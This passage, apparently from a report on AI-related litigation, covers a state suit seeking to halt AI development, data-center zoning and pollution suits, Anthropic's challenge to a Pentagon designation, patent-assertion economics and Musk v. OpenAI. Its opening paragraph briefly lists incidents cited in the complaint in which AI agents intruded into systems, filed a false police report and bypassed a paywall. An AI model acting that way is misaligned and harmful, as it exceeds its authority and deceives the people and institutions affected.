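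The suit avoids several of Hunt's problems. The groups sued in state court, under California's Unfair Competition Law, and named five leading developers, which weakens the argument that stopping one company would achieve nothing. If the companies move the case to federal court and argue that the groups lack federal standing, the federal court will usually send it back. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups also lead their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) with events that have already happened: the Hugging Face intrusion, an attempt to hack a university library, a false report to Philadelphia police and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia vote counts.

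The groups quote the companies to show how serious the risk is. They cite Amodei's estimate, Altman's remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world," and a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't prove that any company is breaking the law now.

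That is probably the suit's weakest point. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To use the "unlawful" part, the groups must identify another law that each company violated, and computer-crime statutes generally require a person to act knowingly. If a company's agent broke into a website without being told to, the company can say it didn't know about the break-in. The incidents at the start of the complaint involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX can ask why an order should cover them. The "unfair" part is more flexible, but a judge may hesitate to use such a vague standard to stop much of an industry's research.

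Delay is the remedy sought in this suit, since the groups say openly that they want development to stop. Even if they lose, they might gain from discovery, which could reveal internal safety records that the companies have not published.

### How a missed notice can stop a data center

A local government must follow certain steps before it approves a data center, and a court can cancel the approval because officials missed one. People can therefore sue over a data center without proving that AI is dangerous, or even mentioning it.

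The Prince William Digital Gateway in northern Virginia was to be one of the world's largest data-center complexes, with up to 37 buildings on about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield. The county's supervisors approved the rezoning in December 2023 after a hearing that lasted more than a day. A homeowners' association and nearby residents sued. In August 2025 Judge Kimberly Irving ruled that the county's newspaper notices for the hearing had not run on the schedule state law requires, and she declared the rezoning void from the beginning. Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld the result in March 2026.

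The late advertisement invalidated the rezoning, even though hundreds of people had spoken at the hearing. A Virginia county has only the powers that the legislature gives it, and the legislature allows it to rezone land only after proper notice. Without that notice, the supervisors had no power to vote. The residents therefore did not need to show that better advertising would have changed anyone's mind, or that the data centers would harm them more than they would benefit the county. The developers lost their right to build, although they had not caused the mistake.

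In principle, the county can fix such a defect by advertising again and holding another vote. But the supervisors who approved the Gateway did so in the last weeks of their term, and the new chair, Deshundra Jefferson, had campaigned against it, so delay moved the decision to a less friendly board. The residents challenged the newspaper notices because they wanted to stop the project, but their case was sound, as the courts' decisions confirm.

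### xAI's gas turbines

Opponents can also sue over a missing pollution permit. The federal Clean Air Act requires large sources of pollution to get a permit before construction and lets private citizens sue violators after giving 60 days' notice. A court can order the violator to stop and to pay the US Treasury a penalty for each day of violation.

In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue xAI over gas turbines at its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Its lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center said xAI had installed as many as 35 turbines without a permit, near neighborhoods that already had poor air quality. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit. About two weeks after the notice, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, and the data center kept running.

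xAI then installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second site. The NAACP sued over those in April 2026. Its legal theory is much the same, that a turbine does not escape the permit rules because it sits on a trailer.

The plaintiffs in these cases seem to want the remedy they request. Neighbors who want cleaner air gain from a permit that limits emissions and requires pollution controls, even if the data center stays open. As the Memphis permit illustrates, a company that obtains a permit before the judge rules removes most of the reason for an injunction, though it may still owe penalties for the period before the permit. A developer can usually solve a permit problem with money and equipment, but if a court voids a rezoning, the developer needs another political vote.

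### How many data centers opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, searched news reports, public records and social media for local opposition to data centers. It counted $64 billion worth of US projects that opponents had helped block ($18 billion) or delay ($46 billion) between May 2024 and March 2025. It reported $98 billion for the following three months.

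Heatmap, an energy news and research company, counted only cancellations. It found at least 25 projects canceled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Its researchers used press reports and public records, and contacted local governments.

Both figures include projects that ended after petitions, crowded hearings, a council's refusal to rezone or a developer's decision to withdraw, so neither is a count of successful lawsuits. The dollar totals come largely from developers' announcements, which may describe buildings that nobody would have financed for years. One huge campus can also outweigh many smaller projects. It is hard to establish that opposition caused a delay when the same project is waiting for power, and a developer who blames neighbors may in fact have lost a tenant.

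The figures are good evidence that local opposition has become a serious obstacle, but they are a poor measure of how often courts stop construction. Most opponents probably win without suing, because they have nothing to challenge if the council rejects a project. Litigation matters most after officials approve one. Even then, the prospect of a suit may influence a lender or a council member without appearing in a court record.

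### Anthropic's suit to keep its limits on military use

An AI company can also go to court to defend its own limits on deployment. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The designation is mainly meant to protect military systems from sabotage by suppliers, but it can also make defense contractors drop a supplier.

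Anthropic sued on March 9. It filed in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, one of which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing its position, which would violate the First Amendment.

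On April 8 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the danger of interfering with how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. They expedited the case. After the two rulings, Anthropic was protected from the wider government ban but remained shut out of defense contracts.

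In the suit, Anthropic asks only that the government not punish it for insisting on its restrictions. The suit cannot make the military accept them, since the department may buy from a supplier with fewer restrictions. Anthropic wanted relief quickly because its customers had a reason to leave for as long as the designation stood, while the government had less need for a quick ruling.

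## What patent suits show about suing for leverage

Challenges to AI laws are still too few and too varied to measure statistically how much pressure they create. Patent suits are easier to study this way because companies face thousands a year and many follow the same pattern. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. A company can infringe a patent without copying anything or knowing the patent exists. A firm that has never made a product can therefore buy a patent and demand money from companies that arrived at the same idea on their own. Firms that make their money this way are called patent assertion entities, or patent trolls by their critics. Their suits come close to the textbook case of suing for nuisance value.

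### How an assertion entity makes money

The most detailed account of the patent assertion business is *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer-protection law. The FTC compelled 22 patent assertion entities to hand over confidential records covering 2009 to 2014.

An entity begins by buying patents. Most entities in the study had little money of their own, so they promised the seller a share of future revenue. They typically set up a new company for each purchase, and that company often held ten patents or fewer. More than three quarters of the patents included software claims. It is often hard to tell exactly what a software patent covers, and a broadly worded one may arguably cover thousands of businesses.

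The entity then chooses whom to sue, and it can sue companies that didn't build the technology. Retailers made up more than 10 percent of the defendants, and many had probably just used a product that someone else made.

The entity then demands payment. Some entities send letters first, but defendants usually pay after they are sued, because a lawsuit starts their costs. The defendant has to search its engineering and financial records, while the entity has few employees or documents and sells no product that the defendant could countersue over.

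Finally, the entity sets a price for the license. The FTC cites a lawyers' survey that put the cost of defending such a suit through the end of discovery at between $300,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the amount at stake. Among entities that relied on lawsuits, 77 percent of licenses brought in less than $300,000. McSweeny (2016), then an FTC commissioner, said the match between the two $300,000 figures was probably no coincidence. Two thirds of these entities' cases settled within a year, while patent suits that reached trial took a median of 29 months.

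The entity's main risk is losing the patent. If a court finds it invalid, the claims against everyone else normally fail too. But a defendant that pays to invalidate the patent also benefits all the other targets, including its competitors, so each has a reason to settle and hope that another will fight.

Four of the 22 entities instead raised money from investors, bought hundreds or thousands of patents and negotiated large licenses, often without suing.

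| | Entities that relied on lawsuits | Entities with large portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the study | 18 | 4 |
| Share of all licenses | 91% | 9% |
| Share of revenue | 20% (about $800 million) | 80% (about $3.2 billion) |
| Licenses that followed a suit | 93% | 29% |
| License size | 77% under $300,000 | 65% over $1 million |

The FTC called the low prices "consistent with nuisance litigation," but they don't prove it, because $200,000 could also be a fair price for a license to a valid patent on a minor feature. If defendants paid only to avoid their remaining legal bills, settlements should shrink as a case goes on and fewer bills remain. *NPE Litigation* (2015), from RPX, a company that sells protection against patent suits, reports that they grow. The likely reason is that weak claims settle early and stronger ones last longer, which would mean that assertion entities bring both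 kinds.

### The $29 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the total cost comes from *The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes* (Bessen and Meurer, 2014). NPE stands for non-practicing entity, a broader group that includes universities and individual inventors. RPX surveyed about 250 companies on what they had spent on NPE claims since 2005. Eighty-two supplied data on lawsuits, and 46 of those also reported on claims that never reached court.

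The average suit cost a company with under $1 billion in revenue $1.75 million in legal fees and settlement, and cost a larger company $8.79 million. The medians were far lower, at $318,000 and $646,000 respectively, because a few very expensive cases pull up the averages. Among the larger companies, the costliest 5 percent of cases accounted for about two thirds of the total cost.

To get a national figure, Bessen and Meurer adjusted the averages for company size and added a share of what companies spent on claims outside court. This gave $3.17 million per suit for a smaller company and $7.59 million for a larger one. Companies mounted 5,842 defenses in 2011, counting a suit against ten companies as ten defenses. If smaller companies mounted 59 percent of them, as they did over the whole period, their costs come to about $10.9 billion and those of larger companies to about $18.2 billion,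 which together make the published $29 billion. By the same arithmetic, about $10 billion of the total is for claims outside court, on which only 46 companies supplied data.

In *Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System*, Schwartz and Kesan (2014) consider $29 billion an upper limit and think the true figure is probably much lower. They argue that companies turn to RPX because patent suits cost them a lot, and that those with the highest costs had the most reason to respond. Of the companies that responded, 72 percent were publicly traded, compared with 14 percent of all defendants in such suits.

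Bessen and Meurer reply that a company can face many suits without paying more for each. They also checked their survey against the accounts of ten publicly traded assertion firms. Those firms' license revenue came to $3.8 million per defendant, almost exactly the survey's average settlement after weighting for company size. Schwartz and Kesan think publicly traded firms demand more than most. If so, the match suggests that both numbers are too high.

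The FTC's later data partly support the critics. The 22 entities it studied and their affiliates collected about $4 billion in nearly six years, while the $29 billion estimate implies roughly $22 billion in payments to patent owners from a single year's claims. The gap is wide, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because the FTC covered only part of the industry. RPX's own estimate for 2014 was $12.2 billion. Some of that difference may come from timing, since Bessen and Meurer assigned the whole eventual cost of a suit to the year the plaintiff filed it.

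Schwartz and Kesan also object to calling the $29 billion a "cost." About three quarters of it is money that defendants paid to patent owners, which economists call a transfer because one side gains what the other loses. The patent system exists partly to make infringers pay, and the full amount would be waste only if the patents were worthless. Defendants' legal fees, at 23 percent of the total, would come to about $6.7 billion. That is still a large sum, but Schwartz and Kesan point out that nobody has compared it with the cost of other complex business suits.

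### Do inventors get the money?

The main defense of assertion entities is that they help small inventors get paid. An inventor with a valid patent often can't afford to enforce it, and a large company that knows this can ignore a request for a license. An assertion entity buys the patent and takes on the risk of suing. Schwartz and Kesan give an example from the 1850s, when I.M. Singer & Co. refused to pay Elias Howe for the lockstitch he had patented and Howe had to sue. Even inventors who never sell a patent may benefit if large companies infringe less because they fear being sued.

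This is a reasonable argument, but the available figures give it little support. Using the accounts of nine of the publicly traded firms, Bessen and Meurer estimate that independent inventors received 5 percent of what defendants spent. Including the money that went to the firms' own research departments raises the figure to 20 percent. The firms' operating costs took 47 percent and their profits 10 percent, and defendants' lawyers took most of the rest. So even if a settlement is a transfer, the parties spent about 70 percent of the money pursuing and resisting the claims.

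Privately held entities may pay inventors more. The FTC tried to find out, but it could not compare the entities because their accounting differed too much. Some, for example, recorded a lawyer's fee as a cost and others as a share of revenue. Inventors who enforce their own patents usually keep most of what they win, so the defense is much stronger for them than for firms that buy patents in order to sue. Schwartz and Kesan estimate that such inventors brought 20 to 30 percent of the 2010 suits by plaintiffs that were not operating companies.

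### Cash-rich targets and research spending

If patent trolls mainly policed infringement, they would sue the companies that infringe, but outsiders can seldom tell which companies do because most cases settle early. *Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) instead examined which publicly traded companies they sued between 2005 and 2015. Companies with cash holdings one standard deviation higher were about twice as likely to be sued. Cash from an unrelated business predicted a suit almost as well as cash from the business that allegedly infringed.

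Any plaintiff prefers a defendant that can pay, so this pattern does not by itself show abuse. But Cohen and colleagues did not find it in patent suits by operating companies or small inventors, or in contract, injury and securities suits. Assertion entities were also about 19 percent more likely to sue a company that was already busy with other litigation, and they favored companies with small legal teams. These findings are hard to explain unless the entities consider how readily a company will pay, apart from whether it infringes.

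The researchers then compared research and development spending among companies sued by non-practicing entities. Some had settled or lost, and the others had won or had the suits dismissed. Spending in the two groups had moved in parallel before the suits. Over the two years after the suit, companies that settled or lost spent less by 1.7 percent of their assets, or about a fifth of average research spending.

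This is the strongest evidence that patent assertion reduces innovation at the companies it targets, but which companies settled was not random. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, a company whose research was already in trouble might have settled more readily. They found no similar drop among companies that lost to operating companies, but that comparison rests on only about 200 observations. All the companies compared had also been sued, so the estimate captures the effect of settling or losing and leaves out any harm a suit does to a company that wins.

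A pending suit can also slow a product. Bessen and Meurer describe a study by the economist Catherine Tucker of a case that Acacia, an assertion firm, brought against several makers of medical-imaging software. The companies' sales of that software fell by a third, which Tucker attributed to their holding back improvements during the case.

### Start-ups and venture capital

Investors' dislike of unresolved lawsuits matters most to start-ups, which depend on outside money. *Startups and Patent Trolls* (Chien 2012) reports a survey of 223 technology start-ups, 79 of which had received a patent demand. About 40 percent of the small companies that had received a demand reported a significant effect on their operations, such as delayed hiring or a changed product. The sample was not random, and founders with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer.

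*The Effect of Patent Litigation and Patent Assertion Entities on Entrepreneurial Activity* (Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker, 2015) compares patent litigation with venture investment by industry and federal court district from 1995 to 2012. Investment rose with litigation up to a point, then fell as litigation increased further. The rise makes sense, since companies fight over patents in promising industries and investors may like to see courts enforce those patents. Kiebzak and colleagues suggest the fall reflects opportunistic suits.

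However, the published coefficients imply a very high turning point of roughly 260 to 380 litigated patents a year in one industry and district, depending on the controls. The average was 2.4. The downward part of the curve covers only a handful of industry-district pairs. In almost all the others, more patent litigation went with more investment.

Investment fell from the start after suits by frequent litigators, whom the researchers used as a stand-in for assertion entities. This result is more relevant but less secure. The label depends only on how often a plaintiff sues, so it can include a manufacturer that guards its patents closely. IPWatchdog (2014) criticized an earlier version in which Tucker counted anyone responsible for more than 20 instances of patent litigation in 17 years. That version estimated that frequent litigators had cost start-ups about $22 billion in investment over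 five years, while National Law Review's *Patent Litigation and the Innovation Economy* gives its lower estimate as at least $8.1 billion. A technology trade association paid for the research. The study shows a correlation that fits start-ups' complaints, but I would not rely on either dollar figure.

### What state anti-troll laws reveal

State laws provide better evidence, because they reduced the threat in some places and left it unchanged in others. Starting with Vermont in 2013, states penalized bad-faith patent demands, such as a vague accusation with a large fee and a short deadline. Patent law is federal, so the states wrote these as consumer-protection laws. They protect any company located in the state, wherever the sender is. A Vermont court can award damages and legal fees, plus $50,000 or three times the total, whichever is greater (Dayani 2023, *Patent Trolls and the Market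 for Acquisitions*).

Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi (2019), in *Patent trolls and startup employment*, studied 32 states that adopted laws against patent trolls at different times. They compared the change in employment at high-tech start-ups after a state adopted its law with the change over the same period in states that had not. This is the closest thing in the field to a natural experiment, in which outside events sort companies into groups almost at random. The laws raised employment at high-tech start-ups by 4.4 percent, mostly at information-technology firms. Better access to venture capital and patent-backed loans explained much of the gain.

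In an earlier version, Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi found a smaller rise of 1.8 percent at small high-tech firms, and no significant change at larger firms or outside high technology. In states with an established venture-capital industry, the number of firms receiving such funding rose by 19 percent. One would expect these patterns if the laws removed a threat mainly to small technology companies.

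Dayani studied 35 states and found that patent assertion entities filed fewer suits after the laws passed. The decline was entirely in suits against small and private defendants, and the number of other patent suits did not change. Acquisitions of independent technology companies fell by 8.3 percent, and the companies that did sell got better prices. Some had apparently been selling themselves to larger companies for protection.

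This work measures how laws against bad-faith patent demands affected companies in the states that passed them, not the total cost of patent assertion. If senders responded by targeting companies in other states, the comparison also overstates the national benefit, because companies in those states became worse off. California, which has more technology start-ups than any other state, had not passed such a law by 2018. States also chose when to act, so a technology boom could have caused both the laws and the hiring. Dayani notes that the pressure for these laws often came from banks or small businesses, which makes that explanation less likely.

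A law about letters probably matters so much because a letter can hurt the recipient even when it earns the sender nothing. A start-up that gets one has to pay a lawyer and explain the claim to its investors. The FTC found no entity in its study that made money from cheap licenses by sending letters without suing, but one notorious sender, MPHJ, wrote to more than 16,000 small companies in 2012 and 2013 and sued none of them, according to Dayani.

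### What *eBay* changed about injunctions

A patent owner can also ask a court to stop sales of an infringing product, and the threat of such an order can be worth far more to the owner than a license fee. NTP, a firm that made no products, won a patent verdict against BlackBerry's maker, which then faced a possible shutdown of its US service. BlackBerry's maker paid $612.5 million to settle in March 2006, although Bessen and Meurer say the patents' validity was doubtful.

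Two months later, the Supreme Court greatly weakened that threat in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange had won a jury verdict over a patent on online sales. The appeals court that hears patent cases followed a general rule of granting permanent injunctions to patent owners who won, but the Supreme Court rejected that rule. To get one, a patent owner must now pass a test much like the one for a preliminary injunction, which includes showing that money would not be enough. Justice Kennedy, joined by three colleagues, warned that some firms used injunctions "as a bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees."

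A firm that only sells licenses has trouble showing that money would not compensate it for infringement, since it already licenses its patents for money. Seaman (2016), in *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay*, found that judges granted injunctions to patent assertion entities in 16 percent of contested cases and to other patent owners in 80 percent. Assertion entities can still go to the US International Trade Commission, which does not apply the *eBay* test and can ban infringing imports, including AI chips and servers made abroad.

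Operating companies kept more of this leverage, because they often compete with the company they sue and can say that they are losing customers. A preliminary injunction can force a small company to stop selling its product before trial. It then loses revenue just as its legal bills arrive, so it may accept bad terms. *Tilting the Table?* (Lanjouw and Lerner, 2001) examined 252 patent suits and found that plaintiffs who asked for a preliminary injunction tended to be larger and financially stronger. This is consistent with predatory use, but large companies may also ask because they have more sales to protect. The suits predate *eBay* and *Winter*, and preliminary injunctions are harder to get today.

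### Patent-office review and the new limits on it

In 2012 defendants gained a cheaper way to attack a patent, called inter partes review. A company asks the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel a patent because earlier patents or publications disclosed the invention or made it obvious. A defendant must file within a year of receiving the complaint. If the office accepts the request, a panel of its judges normally rules within another year, and the court often pauses the infringement suit in the meantime. The defendant may avoid most of discovery, while the plaintiff risks losing the patent on which all its other claims depend.

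Since 2025 the patent office has turned away many more requests to review patents without deciding whether the patent is valid, which the law allows its director to do. In February 2025 it withdrew guidance that had limited such refusals when a court case was already under way. In June it began to refuse some requests because the patent was more than six years old and its owner had "settled expectations." In October the director, John Squires, took over the panels' job of deciding whether to open a review. He also proposed rules that would block many reviews when a court is likely to rule first, and would make challengers give up some of their arguments in court.

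Supporters of the limits say that a patent is worth little to an inventor if large companies can challenge it repeatedly, and such challenges do burden small patent owners. But the limits are especially useful to assertion entities. Cohen and colleagues found that these entities sue more as a patent nears expiration, and Schwartz and Kesan note that they often choose fast courts. Old patents asserted in fast courts are now among the hardest to get reviewed. A defendant without access to review has to make its case in court at much greater expense, so nuisance settlements should rise. The increase will be hard to measure because the parties usually keep the amounts secret.

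### Patent suits against AI developers and users

Large AI developers fit the profile of a target because they have a lot of cash, sell software and are already busy with other lawsuits. Singular Computing brought one of the largest AI patent claims to reach a jury, seeking $1.67 billion from Google. Its founder, Joseph Bates, said that Google had used his designs in its AI processors after he described them to the company. The two sides settled in January 2024, on the day set for closing arguments, and did not disclose the terms. Bates was enforcing patents on his own inventions, so the case resembles Howe's fight with Singer more than a nuisance suit.

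Businesses that only use AI are more exposed to small claims. A shop that adds a chatbot to its website, much like the retailers in the FTC's data, did not write the software and can't easily judge whether a patent covers it. Some AI vendors promise to pay customers' legal costs in intellectual-property cases, which gives the plaintiff a stronger opponent.

Counts of AI patent suits depend heavily on how researchers define them. Federal courts file ordinary patent cases under a single code, whatever the technology, so a researcher has to read the complaints and decide, for example, whether a suit over a networking chip in an AI data center is about AI. The count will also rise as more products include AI, even if patent assertion entities don't change their behavior.

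Courts have made some AI patents easier to defeat. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), which concerned scheduling television broadcasts and live events, the federal appeals court for patent cases held that a company cannot patent the mere use of ordinary machine-learning methods on a new kind of data. The trial judge had dismissed the case before discovery, and dismissal that early spares a defendant most of the expense that would push it to settle. The ruling helps less against patents on chips or new training methods. Judges can also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees in exceptional patent cases, a power the Supreme Court broadened in *Octane Fitness* (2014).

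### Which findings apply to other AI disputes

The evidence on unequal costs applies most directly to claims for money. If a plaintiff has few documents and an AI company has millions, the company may pay to avoid searching them, whether the claim concerns a patent or a consumer's data. Suits between rival AI developers are different, because each has files to search and products the other can sue over. The FTC found that in the wireless-chip industry, 1 percent of manufacturers' patent licenses came from litigation, compared with nearly 90 percent for assertion entities that relied on lawsuits. The findings on start-ups probably apply to any serious claim against a young AI company.

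Very little of this applies to a company's challenge to a state law. xAI did not sue Colorado for money, so it had no settlement demand to set just below the state's legal costs. A state can offer to delay or change the law, and Colorado agreed to a pause. Discovery may also burden the company more than the state, because the company holds most of the facts about its product. The estimates of settlement costs and lost research therefore don't measure how much these challenges cost the public.

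In *eBay*, the Supreme Court reduced patent owners' leverage by making injunctions harder to get, without limiting anyone's right to sue. A company that challenges a technology law on free-speech grounds can still usually get a preliminary injunction if it shows it will probably win, because courts treat lost speech as irreparable harm. That reason is weaker when a company's main complaint about an AI law is the cost of complying with it.

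## Lawsuits between rival AI companies

Patent assertion entities get paid because settling costs the target less than defending the suit. This pressure to settle matters little between large AI developers. After xAI lost a trade-secret case to OpenAI in June 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay just over $1 million in legal expenses, according to *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the time, so the expenses were about a millionth of its valuation.

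A lawsuit can hinder a competitor even if the plaintiff never collects damages. Investors may wait or demand better terms while a judge could still undo the company's restructuring. Executives lose days to depositions and testimony, and discovery gives the plaintiff's lawyers access to their private messages. An engineer who sees a former colleague named in a complaint may hesitate to change jobs. Potential partners may avoid the company if they expect to become co-defendants.

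Elon Musk and his companies have brought three of the most prominent cases, all against OpenAI.

| | Musk v. OpenAI | xAI v. OpenAI | X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in federal court | August 2024 | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Main claim | OpenAI betrayed its nonprofit mission | OpenAI encouraged engineers to steal trade secrets | Apple and OpenAI shut rivals out of the iPhone |
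| Main result | Dismissed as too late, May 18, 2026 | Dismissed without leave to amend, June 15, 2026 | Claims against Apple dropped, September 2026 |
| What remains | Musk said he would appeal | xAI has appealed | Claims against OpenAI |

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit by making its competitors' costs higher. A competitor with higher costs charges more or sells less, which lets the company raise its own price, win customers, or both. The company gains as soon as its competitors cut back, even if all of them survive. In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss until its competitors leave the market and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs may also raise the company's own costs, but it is still profitable if the price the company can charge for its existing output rises by more than its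 average cost.

Legal fees don't fit this theory well. They don't grow with each new customer, so they give a company no reason to charge more for its chatbot. A lawsuit is more likely to weaken a competitor by delaying an investment or a hire.

Suppose a suit costs each side $20 million in fees and delays the defendant's new data center, so the defendant loses $400 million in sales. If a quarter of those sales go to the plaintiff, at a profit of 40 cents on the dollar, the plaintiff earns $40 million, or $20 million after fees. If only a tenth go to the plaintiff, it earns $16 million and loses $4 million after fees. The remaining sales go to other competitors, who paid nothing toward the suit. A small company in a market with several strong competitors therefore has little financial reason to sue the leader unless it expects to win, though its owner may have other reasons.

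### Musk's claims and the refused injunction

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018 after the founders fought over control. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. He sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in state court in early 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August.

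Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. An organization that accepts a gift for a specific charitable purpose must use it for that purpose, and Musk said that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and built a business that made them rich. He also claimed unjust enrichment and accused Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, of aiding the breach. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

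In late 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's plan to free its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control. Investors in OpenAI's latest funding round could ask for their money back if it failed to convert within two years, so an injunction could have done serious damage long before a verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025. An injunction requires likely success, and she thought the evidence that Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust was evenly balanced. But she took the claim seriously enough to offer an expedited trial in the fall of 2025, though it began the following spring.

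### The $97.4 billion bid and OpenAI's counterclaims

Three weeks before that ruling, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days. The nonprofit was entitled to a fair price for giving up control, however, and even a rejected offer could make it harder for the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to accept a much lower price.

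OpenAI filed counterclaims in April 2025, alleging that Musk's bid, lawsuits and media attacks were part of a harassment campaign. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports OpenAI's allegation that Musk had tried to damage its ability to raise money with misleading statements and a "sham bid." In August, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims. The same order dismissed three of Musk's own claims, two of them for racketeering. The bid was easier for OpenAI to challenge than the lawsuit, because the right to petition protects a lawsuit unless it is a sham.

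The judge's refusal to dismiss meant only that OpenAI's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The evidence on whether Musk meant to buy the company is mixed. He had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about helping to finance the purchase, which suggests he was serious. But his lawyers told the court he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its conversion, so he may have cared more about stopping the conversion than about owning OpenAI. The jury's verdict the following year concerned Musk's claims and did not settle whether the bid was a sham.

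### The 2026 trial

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk testified over three days, and Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. Musk sought to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman from its board, and win damages that The Decoder puts at $134 billion. He asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The cutoff for each claim was counted back from the date he made it. For the charitable-trust claim, OpenAI had to show that the harm occurred before August 5, 2021, three years before the federal suit. The cutoffs were August 5, 2022, for unjust enrichment and November 14, 2021, for the claim against Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. By August 2021, OpenAI had openly run its for-profit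 arm for two years and had taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its employees to build a competitor.

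Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In a post quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. That question will be hard to reopen on appeal. The judge noted that the date the deadline passed was an issue of fact (Fortune, 2026), and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence.

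### A competitor's suit or a donor's grievance?

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in his opening argument, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026). The order of events supports him. Musk first sued after ChatGPT had succeeded and after he had started xAI, and he later added xAI as a plaintiff. His bid would have given him control of OpenAI's technology. Before leaving OpenAI, he had sought control of a proposed for-profit version and suggested merging it into Tesla, his car company. That history is hard to reconcile with an objection to any for-profit structure.

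Musk's grievance still had substance. He had given a large sum to an organization that described itself as a nonprofit working for humanity's benefit, and its leaders later held stakes worth billions. People with no stake in xAI shared his concern. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, filed a brief supporting the injunction, and twelve former OpenAI employees filed their own in April 2025. OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit but pursued his own inquiry into the restructuring.

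Musk's request that damages go to the charity is consistent with either a disinterested motive or a competitive one. He would not have received the money, but an award of $134 billion would have come out of the business that competes with xAI. The jury's finding on timing is slightly better evidence of his motive, because a donor who mainly cared about the mission could have sued in 2019 or 2020, although people often tolerate a wrong until it becomes large. Musk probably had both motives, and the law did not require him to have only one.

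### What the suit did to OpenAI

OpenAI changed its restructuring plan while the case was pending. In May 2025 it dropped its proposal to free the business from the nonprofit's control. In October it completed a restructuring in which a foundation controls the company and at first owned about 26 percent of it. OpenAI valued that stake at roughly $130 billion, more than Musk's group had offered for the nonprofit's assets.

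The two attorneys general are a better explanation for OpenAI's May decision than Musk's lawsuit and bid. They had the power to block the transaction, while Musk had already failed to get an injunction. OpenAI attributed the decision to its discussions with them and with civic leaders. Musk's bid may have given the attorneys general more leverage over the price, but nobody has shown that it did.

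The suit did not prevent OpenAI from raising money. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024, two months after the federal filing, and at $852 billion by the time of the verdict. They might have paid even more without the case, but the difference was probably too small to slow OpenAI down. The clearest remaining risk was to its stock offering, because a loss could have forced the company to restructure again. Fortune wrote that the verdict could clear the way for an offering, which suggests that the suit was a serious threat but does not show that OpenAI had postponed its plans because of it.

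The demands on executives' time are easier to establish. Altman and Brockman had to prepare for and attend a public trial while running OpenAI, but Musk had to do the same while running his own companies.

### What outsiders learned from the records

The case produced one of the fullest public records of an AI company's founders arguing over who would control it. In 2017 emails, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, warned Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that outperforms people at most work). Brockman wrote in private notes that year that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk.

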